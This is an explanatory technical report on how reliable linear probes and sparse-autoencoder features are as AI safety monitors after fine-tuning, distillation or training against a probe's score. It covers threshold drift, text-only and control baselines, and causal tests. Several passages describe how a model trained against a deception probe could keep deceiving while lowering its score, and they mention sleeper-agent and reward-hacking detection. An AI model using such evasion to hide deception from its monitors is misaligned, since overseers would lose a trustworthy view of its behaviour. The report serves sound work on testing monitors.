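# Reliability of Interpretability Probes and Feature Readings Under Training Pressure

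## What a probe reading is and how training can change it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes that text. Researchers first built probes to study what neural networks represent, and AI developers now also use them as safety monitors. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, and it can pick up properties that the model does not report in its output. But a developer fits a probe to one version of a model, and that model may then change. Companies update their models, customers fine-tune them, and some researchers train a model on the probe's own score. After any of these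 steps, the probe still produces a score for every input, but the score may no longer reflect the property the probe was built to predict.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces an activation, which is a vector (a list of numbers). In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation holds 4,096 numbers. Most probes use activations from a single layer, and researchers often average them over several tokens to get one vector for a whole prompt.

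The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset:

score = w·x + b

Researchers find the weights w and the offset b by collecting texts with known labels, recording the model's activations on them and fitting a logistic regression. This standard method finds values that give positive examples high scores and negative examples low ones. A score of 0 means an estimated 50% probability that the example is positive.

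As a small example, suppose an activation has three numbers instead of 4,096, and a deception probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0) and offset b = −1. On a deceptive answer the model computes x = (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. On an honest answer it computes x = (0.5, 1, 0), so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These scores correspond to deception probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.27. The third number has weight 0, so it could take any value without changing either score. In 4,096 dimensions too, only movement along w changes the score, so a model's activations can rotate a good deal and leave a probe working.

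Researchers can also compute w without regression, by averaging the activations of each class and subtracting one mean from the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes a well-known case involving "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic researchers took the activations on a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", subtracted those on the same question followed by "no", and used the difference to score other prompts. This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

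A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns h into a list z of entry strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training the SAE minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many entries at once. The dictionaries are big. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model whose activations hold 1,152 numbers, Google's public SAEs have between 16,384 and 262,144 entries. These use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold, so a slight movement of the activation can switch an entry on or off.

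People or another language model then name each dictionary entry by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing their common theme. A label such as "deception" is therefore a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal role in how the model expresses it. More commonly, the word refers to any direction or dictionary entry that someone takes to represent a concept.

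### Ranking inputs and flagging them

Researchers mostly grade probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A working monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an input. The threshold determines the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

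Suppose later training adds 1 to the first number of every activation in the example above. The deceptive answer now scores 3.5 and the honest one scores 1. Their order is the same, so the AUC is unchanged, but a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags both answers.

Updating a real model can change a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUC. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to a later version of the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Updates can also make a probe miss more harmful prompts. Between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct,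 the share it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, too little to reveal the problem.

A threshold can also fail on an unchanged model if the inputs change. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench, depending on the model.

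A misplaced threshold is much easier to fix than a degraded ranking. If the ranking is intact, the developer can score some harmless prompts on the new model and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this and brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first group. If the ranking has degraded, moving the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms.

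### Three claims behind a good score

A high AUC can support the claim that a property is decodable, that the probe is specific to that property, or that the model uses what the probe reads. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and people often take a high AUC as proof of more than it shows.

Decodability means only that the activations contain information a classifier can use to predict the property. Good accuracy on held-out examples is direct evidence of decodability. Poor accuracy is weaker evidence against it, because the probe may be too simple to extract the information.

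Specificity means that the probe responds to the property and not to something that merely accompanies it. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may be detecting which word is present, because most words belong to one category. Harm probes have the same problem. Tsatsos compared them with a classifier that had access only to the characters of the prompt. On XSTest the probes clearly outperformed it, with AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 against 0.728. On OR-Bench the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A probe should pass this kind of comparison, along with other control tests, before anyone relies on it.

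The strongest claim, the one about use, is that the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe reads. A model can carry information without acting on it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a task in which the prompt assigns six items to six owners and then asks for one owner's item. At the end of its pretraining, Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, answered 272 of 400 such questions wrongly. In 225 of those cases, a probe on its activations identified the right item. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this does not show where the fault lies, because even when the model answers wrongly, a suitable decoder could still recover the right answer from its scores.

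A probe's direction also doesn't have to control anything. In a study of medical errors by language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two sets of directions for distinguishing three kinds of failure. The sets differed but classified about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is about a third. Accuracy alone could not show which set, if either, to intervene on. Showing that a model uses a direction requires changing the activation and checking whether the behaviour changes too, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Features as Rewards*.

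A probe can monitor a fixed model even if the model does not use the direction the probe reads. The sleeper-agent detector, for example, worked whether or not the model relied on the direction the detector read. During training, it matters whether the model uses the direction, because if the behaviour does not depend on it, training can change either the behaviour or the reading without changing the other.

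### The training methods involved

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a phase called pretraining. All later training is called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as having many stages. Most experiments on probes involve one of four post-training methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. For recent reasoning models, distillation means supervised fine-tuning on responses that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models this way, using about 800,000 samples.

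Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the update makes answers more probable if they scored well compared with the rest of their group. The GRPO objective in *WildTrace* (2026) also contains a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

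The interpretation of a change in probe readings depends on where the training text comes from. SFT and DPO normally use a fixed dataset, so the developer can score the same texts before and after training and see how the readings changed. Under GRPO, the model generates new text throughout training, so a fall in the average score may reflect different answers, different activations on the same kind of answer, or both.

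### How training breaks a reading

Most training has nothing to do with any probe, but when a developer fine-tunes a model on arithmetic or tool use, the weights change and the activations on any given text move, partly along w. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that when probes performed worse after fine-tuning, new probes fitted on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance. The activations usually still contained the distinction, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it. The damage also depended on the subject of the training, and fine-tuning aimed at privacy hurt the probes for private information most.

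The overall size of the change in a model's activations is a poor guide to how much it damages the readings taken from them. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared activations on the same texts before and after. The cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, never fell below 0.96, but the similarity of the SAE entries computed from them fell as low as 0.557.

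Training guided by the reading carries a further risk. When the probe's score is part of what training rewards, a lower deception score may not mean less deception. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a standard example from language-model training, developers train a model against a learned stand-in for human preference, and the stand-in's score can keep rising while true preference levels off or falls, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

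The three-number example shows how this could happen to a probe. The deceptive answer had the activation (1.5, 0.5, 0) and a score of 1.5, and the developer now penalises high scores. Training could make the model write an honest answer instead, which is the aim. It could also keep the deceptive answer but move its activation to (0.5, 1, 2), which lowers the score to −1, the same as the honest answer's. The third number now carries the information about deception. The original probe gives that number no weight, but later layers can still use it. The original probe's scores would therefore suggest that training had completely succeeded, even though a retrained probe would separate the two answers again.

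Whether real training takes this second route depends on the set-up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Cundy and Gleave in which preference training with a lie detector produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others. Methods also differ in how they use the probe's score in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's weights directly through the probe's score, so the update acts on the activations the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues instead computed their probe rewards on the original model's activations, which the training could not alter.

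Someone who relies on a probe through a training run therefore needs to know, before the run, whether the probe responds to the property itself or to a correlate. They also need to know whether the old probe or an old SAE, and its threshold, will still work on the new model. During the run, they need to check whether the score still follows the behaviour from one checkpoint to the next. If the score is to influence training, they need a way to use it that doesn't teach evasion. When a reading changes, they need to find out whether the behaviour changed or only where the model represents it.

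## Testing what a probe reads before relying on it

A probe with an AUC of 0.99 on held-out prompts may have learned to recognise harmful requests, or only the kind of sentence that harmful requests tend to use in one dataset. Because the AUC is the same in both cases, researchers use several other tests to tell them apart. The first few need little more than labelled prompts, and the last requires changing the model's activations while it runs.

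### A text-only classifier

The easiest test is to train an ordinary text classifier on the same prompts and labels, without any activations. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model's internal computation contributed anything.

Probes for malicious prompts can fail this test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired collections of malicious prompts, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, with collections of ordinary instructions and questions, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They fitted probes to the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. But naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100%, and most exceeded 95%. A probe could therefore score almost perfectly on such data by detecting only keywords.

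XSTest is a fairer test because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos also grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart and held out one group at a time, so the probes and text classifiers were tested on types of prompt absent from their training data. The strongest text baseline, a classifier that used short character sequences, had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length alone. The probes beat this baseline in all eight held-out groups for all four models. The models' activations therefore contained information about harm that these text features did not capture.

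A stronger text classifier might still have closed the gap. *Structured but Silent* (2026) partly addresses this with a test on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted what kind of capability each query required with 79% accuracy. Two text classifiers, one using word sequences and the other using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning), each reached about 62%.

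Developers can also choose training data whose text reveals less about the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes deception probes trained on pairs of examples that have the same factual statement as the response but different system prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for dishonesty. The method drops the last five tokens of the response, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the..." without the word that would make the statement true or false. The response text then gives no clue to the label, but the activations on it may still carry traces of the system prompt. Such a probe could be detecting an instruction to lie rather than a model deceiving on its own.

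### Control labels and random networks

A probe can also do well because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labels from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, it predicted a random tag that they had assigned to each word in the vocabulary and kept the same wherever the word appeared. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

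Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

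The comparison can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Control labels have to preserve any structure the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC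 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

However, high control accuracy does not always come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that got 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate what the probe learns, because the labels still depend on the word and the model's activations carry information about the word.

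Another control replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports similar results in neural networks with random weights. For example, a simple probe on a random-weight version of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

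A probe can appear to work even on a network with random weights, for several reasons. An activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a researcher who tries many of them across many layers will find some that correlate with the label by luck. A standard statistical correction removes that problem. It is harder to rule out that the probe is reading the input itself, because random layers scramble the input without destroying it. If a review contains "terrible", some trace of the word survives, and a probe can learn to use it. Many different explanations may also fit the same activations equally well, so finding one that fits is weak evidence that the network works that way.

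The proposed remedy is to fit the same kind of probe to many randomised copies of the network and count how often a random copy does at least as well. If this happens k times in B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Using 100 copies, the paper found that no layer of the trained BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random networks on sentiment, although every layer easily beat guessing. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better than random layers, so training had contributed to the result.

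If a probe is no more accurate on the trained model than on randomly initialised networks, its accuracy gives no evidence that the trained model computed the information, though the model may still contain it. SAE features with plausible labels need the same comparison, because SAEs also find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

### Prompts from another source

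A probe that has learned the phrasing of its training dataset can still score well on held-out prompts from that dataset, because they are phrased in similar ways. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two collections of malicious prompts, then tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only malicious prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on its own data but caught only 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench. It was also 94.6% accurate on harmless prompts from Dolly, so it was labeling almost every prompt in all three datasets harmless. Probes trained on the other malicious collection did better but still caught only 10.5% to 43.4% of the malicious test prompts.

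To find out what the probes were reading, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the same prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, although only the phrasing had changed. The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

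Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. But the models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time when the researchers asked them directly. The probes had instead learned an easier rule that worked on their training data. This result is evidence against probes trained on mismatched datasets, and weaker evidence against probes in general.

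The second dataset used by Tsatsos supports this more moderate reading. The probes trained on XSTest's matched prompts did worse on OR-Bench without collapsing:

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Benign but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught at XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
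| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The Llama probe had the second-best AUC on XSTest and the worst on OR-Bench, where its lead over the text classifier was only 0.03 and their uncertainty intervals overlapped. A developer choosing between these models on XSTest alone would have had no warning of the poor OR-Bench result. But the OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

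Deception probes also need such tests, because datasets of lies tend to contain villains, high stakes and role-play. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a probe may respond to these features rather than to deception. Their stress test for two published deception probes uses only honest text written to contain such surface cues, so every flag is a false positive. It complements a text-only baseline by checking for a specific, predictable error.

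Probes can work on data from a different source than their training data. Tsatsos describes a study of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In that study, Bergen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on synthetic examples, using the difference between the class means, and the probes also worked in evaluation environments they hadn't been trained on. The test changed the task but not the model, so it is evidence that the probes detect more than quirks of the synthetic examples. It doesn't show whether they would still work after training changed the model.

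A probe trained on short inputs can fail on long ones, even when the subject stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on long prompts, in which a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.13% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% and 87.88%.

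The averaging explains much of this. If a harmful request has 10 tokens scoring 3 each and the surrounding code has 9,990 tokens scoring −1 each, the average is about −0.996, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Taking the highest token score instead would find the request, but in a long document it is also more likely that some harmless token scores high by chance. One probe trained with attention and then switched to taking maximum scores missed no long attacks, but it flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

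The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest window score, so a short request can still stand out but one odd token matters less. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, despite having no long prompts in its training data. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train. The windowed probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

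### The threshold on new data

AUC does not depend on the threshold, so testing the threshold requires setting it on the first dataset and counting the errors on the second. The last column of the table gives the results for thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts. Even the Qwen2.5-32B probe, which ranked OR-Bench prompts best, missed about two-thirds of the toxic ones because it scored them lower than unsafe XSTest prompts.

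The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. At their default threshold, the probes that Tsatsos tested caught 59% to 81% of toxic OR-Bench prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tested on only those two groups, they would look like usable monitors, because their problem with false positives became clear only on benign prompts that sound dangerous.

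Wang and colleagues' results on new datasets leave some doubt on this point. They reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the collapse in accuracy could reflect both poor ranking and a misplaced threshold, and resetting the threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Their paraphrasing experiment is better evidence that the probes responded to phrasing, because changing only the phrasing moved harmless prompts across the threshold.

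Real attacks are also rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than caught attacks. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then in a million prompts the probe would catch about 91 of 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by giving the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss rate. They also tested sending uncertain cases to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

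### Intervening on the direction

None of these tests shows that the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers change the activation and observe the model's behaviour. The usual method deletes the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where h is the activation and ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Researchers commonly take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

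*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion is safe. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After deleting a probe's direction, he fitted a new probe to the altered activations, and it worked as well as the original. In one model, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion.

Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the activation, in which case the effect on performance doesn't show whether the model needs that information. Suppose the model stores the same value twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if later layers depend on the first copy and doesn't change if they depend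 on the second, even though y is still in the activation in both cases.

Jiang proposes repeatedly fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the loss in accuracy with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. A pretrained Mamba model, which uses a different design from a transformer, lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when a single direction was deleted, but almost all of it when the full set was deleted. These were small models on artificial tasks, and the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find.

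Deleting more directions creates the opposite danger, that the intervention also damages other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This selectivity is unrelated to the one used with control labels.) Both run from 0 to 1. The researchers measured them with validation probes, which they trained on separate data and didn't use to design the intervention. They combined the two scores as

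reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This average is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing cannot score well through perfect selectivity.

In the test, BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so the interventions aimed to change whether the subject was represented as singular or plural without affecting the number of the nearby noun, "keys". Repeatedly deleting probe directions, which is Jiang's basic method, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78 at its most reliable setting. A method that used the probe's gradient to push activations towards the opposite value had a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of 0.40. The best method in BERT's final layer, which moved activations across the probes' boundaries, had a completeness of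 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Interventions generally became less selective when they were made strong enough.

With a harmfulness probe, an intervention with low selectivity could stop the model refusing by damaging its representation of the topic or tone. An intervention with low completeness could leave the refusals unchanged because enough of the harmfulness information survives. Anyone reporting either result therefore needs to measure both scores. It is less clear which intervention is best. The early version of the study found linear interventions more reliable in later layers, but the published version (Canby and colleagues, 2025) found nonlinear ones more reliable almost everywhere. Both versions found a trade-off between the two scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method achieves perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and is more reliable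 than three earlier methods on most of its tests.

A probe that fails a causal test, in which researchers intervene on the model, can still be suitable for monitoring a fixed model. Gupta and colleagues argue more broadly that the evidence a study needs depends on its claim, and that claims about causes need more evidence than claims about behaviour. Good results on new data are enough for a developer who only wants to flag prompts, but a developer who wants to use the probe to change the model's behaviour also needs the causal test.

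### When training changes the correlate

A probe that relies on a correlate is probably the most vulnerable to training that changes that correlate. This is an inference, because the experiments described here changed the prompts, the labels or the activations. None of them trained a model to alter the correlate and then retested the original probe.

Suppose a harmfulness probe relies mostly on alarming phrasing, and a developer fine-tunes the model to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. That training could change how the model processes alarming phrasing, which could shift the probe's scores even if the model's representation of actual harm stays the same. A probe that reads harm itself would be affected only if the training also changed how the model represents harm.

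The danger is greater if the developer trains the model to lower the score. If a deception probe responds to a dramatic tone, the model could lower its score by telling the same lie plainly, which may be easier to learn than honesty. In the paraphrasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, their Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 79.4% of harmless prompts derived from AdvBench before paraphrasing and 4.0% afterwards. Training could teach a model to make a similar change in the phrasing of its own answers.

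Training changes some correlates more easily than others. It does not alter the words in a user's prompt, and the probes that Tsatsos tested kept nearly all their AUC on successor models even though they partly read the appearance of harm. Post-training directly changes the tone, length and style of a model's own answers, so a probe that relies on those features deserves the most suspicion before a training run.

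## Reusing a linear probe on a fine-tuned or distilled model

When a fine-tuned or distilled version replaces a model, the developer can fit a new probe or reuse the old one unchanged. Reusing it avoids collecting new activations, and sometimes new labels, for every release. Whether reuse works depends on how training moved the activations relative to the probe's weights.

### How a change in activations changes the score

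Suppose training moves the activation on some input from x to x + Δx. The probe keeps its weights w and offset b, so its score changes by

(w·(x + Δx) + b) − (w·x + b) = w·Δx

Movement perpendicular to w adds nothing to this product, however large it is.

Movement along w changes the scores. If w·Δx is the same for every input, all scores shift by the same amount, which can change which inputs cross a fixed threshold but doesn't affect the AUC. If w·Δx is lower for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, the two groups of scores move closer together and the AUC falls. Training can also widen the spread of scores within each group, which lowers the AUC even if the group averages don't change.

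A small shift in all scores matters because a monitor's threshold usually sits far in the tail of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags the top 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and raising every score by a full standard deviation increases it to 9.2%.

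Shire and Kim checked how much of the drift in real models comes from such simple changes. They took the scores of harmless prompts before an update, shifted and stretched them to match the mean and standard deviation after it, and counted how many crossed the old threshold:

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The count matched the actual change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, and in 77.3% of the 22 where the rate had changed. Most of the drift was therefore a shift and a stretch of the whole distribution. The calculation needs scores from the updated model, so it can be used to explain drift but not to forecast it.

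### What a rotation should cost

Researchers often use an angle to summarise how training changed a representation. They subtract the mean activation on safe prompts from the mean on unsafe prompts in the original model, do the same in the new model, and measure the angle θ between the two differences. Under simple assumptions, this angle determines how much accuracy an old probe loses on the new model.

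Assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, with the same spread σ in every direction, and that the class means lie a distance D apart. The separation is d′ = D/σ. A probe that points straight from one mean to the other gives the two classes average scores that differ by D (taking w to have length 1). Now draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. The difference between their scores has mean D and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of the two scores add. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

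AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If the probe instead makes an angle θ with the line between the means, the average scores differ by only D cos θ. The spread of the scores is still σ, because each class has the same spread in every direction. The separation is therefore d′ cos θ, and the probe's AUC is Φ(d′ cos θ/√2).

Tsatsos fitted a new probe to DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, and got an AUC of 0.930, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.09. Distillation had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 35.1°. Multiplying 2.09 by cos 35.1° (0.818) gives an expected d′ of 1.71 for the base model's probe on the distilled model, or an AUC of about 0.886. The measured AUC was 0.897.

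Losing 18% of the separation lowers AUC by only 0.044 here, because AUC changes slowly once it is near 0.9. The prediction is also relative to the best probe on the new model, but a developer will more likely compare the old probe's AUC on the new model with its AUC on the old model, which was 0.908. The distilled model separated the two classes better than its base did, which made up for part of the loss.

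### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos ran this comparison on four base models, each with two successors: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the base model developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. He fitted a probe to each base model on XSTest prompts and applied it unchanged to both successors, along with the means and standard deviations it uses to rescale its inputs. All models received the same raw text, without chat formatting.

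The predicted AUC in the results table is calculated with the formula above from the rotation and the AUC of a probe retrained on the successor.

| Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | Predicted from rotation | Retrained probe | Old probe's change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
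| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.886 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.889 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
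| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the base probe's AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, which no probe was trained on, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. For these models, the base probe ranked prompts about as well after the update as before it.

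The average losses are small, but the estimates are imprecise. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and the confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045. The loss can also be much larger on one kind of prompt than on average. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for the Llama models, the average loss after distillation was 0.019, but the loss on prompts about historical events was 0.125.

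### Why the angle did not predict the loss

AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the five largest rotations of the probe direction, all above 30°, and by +0.027 and +0.006 for the two smallest, both about 17°. A developer who rejected a probe because its direction had rotated by 35° would therefore have discarded one that still worked.

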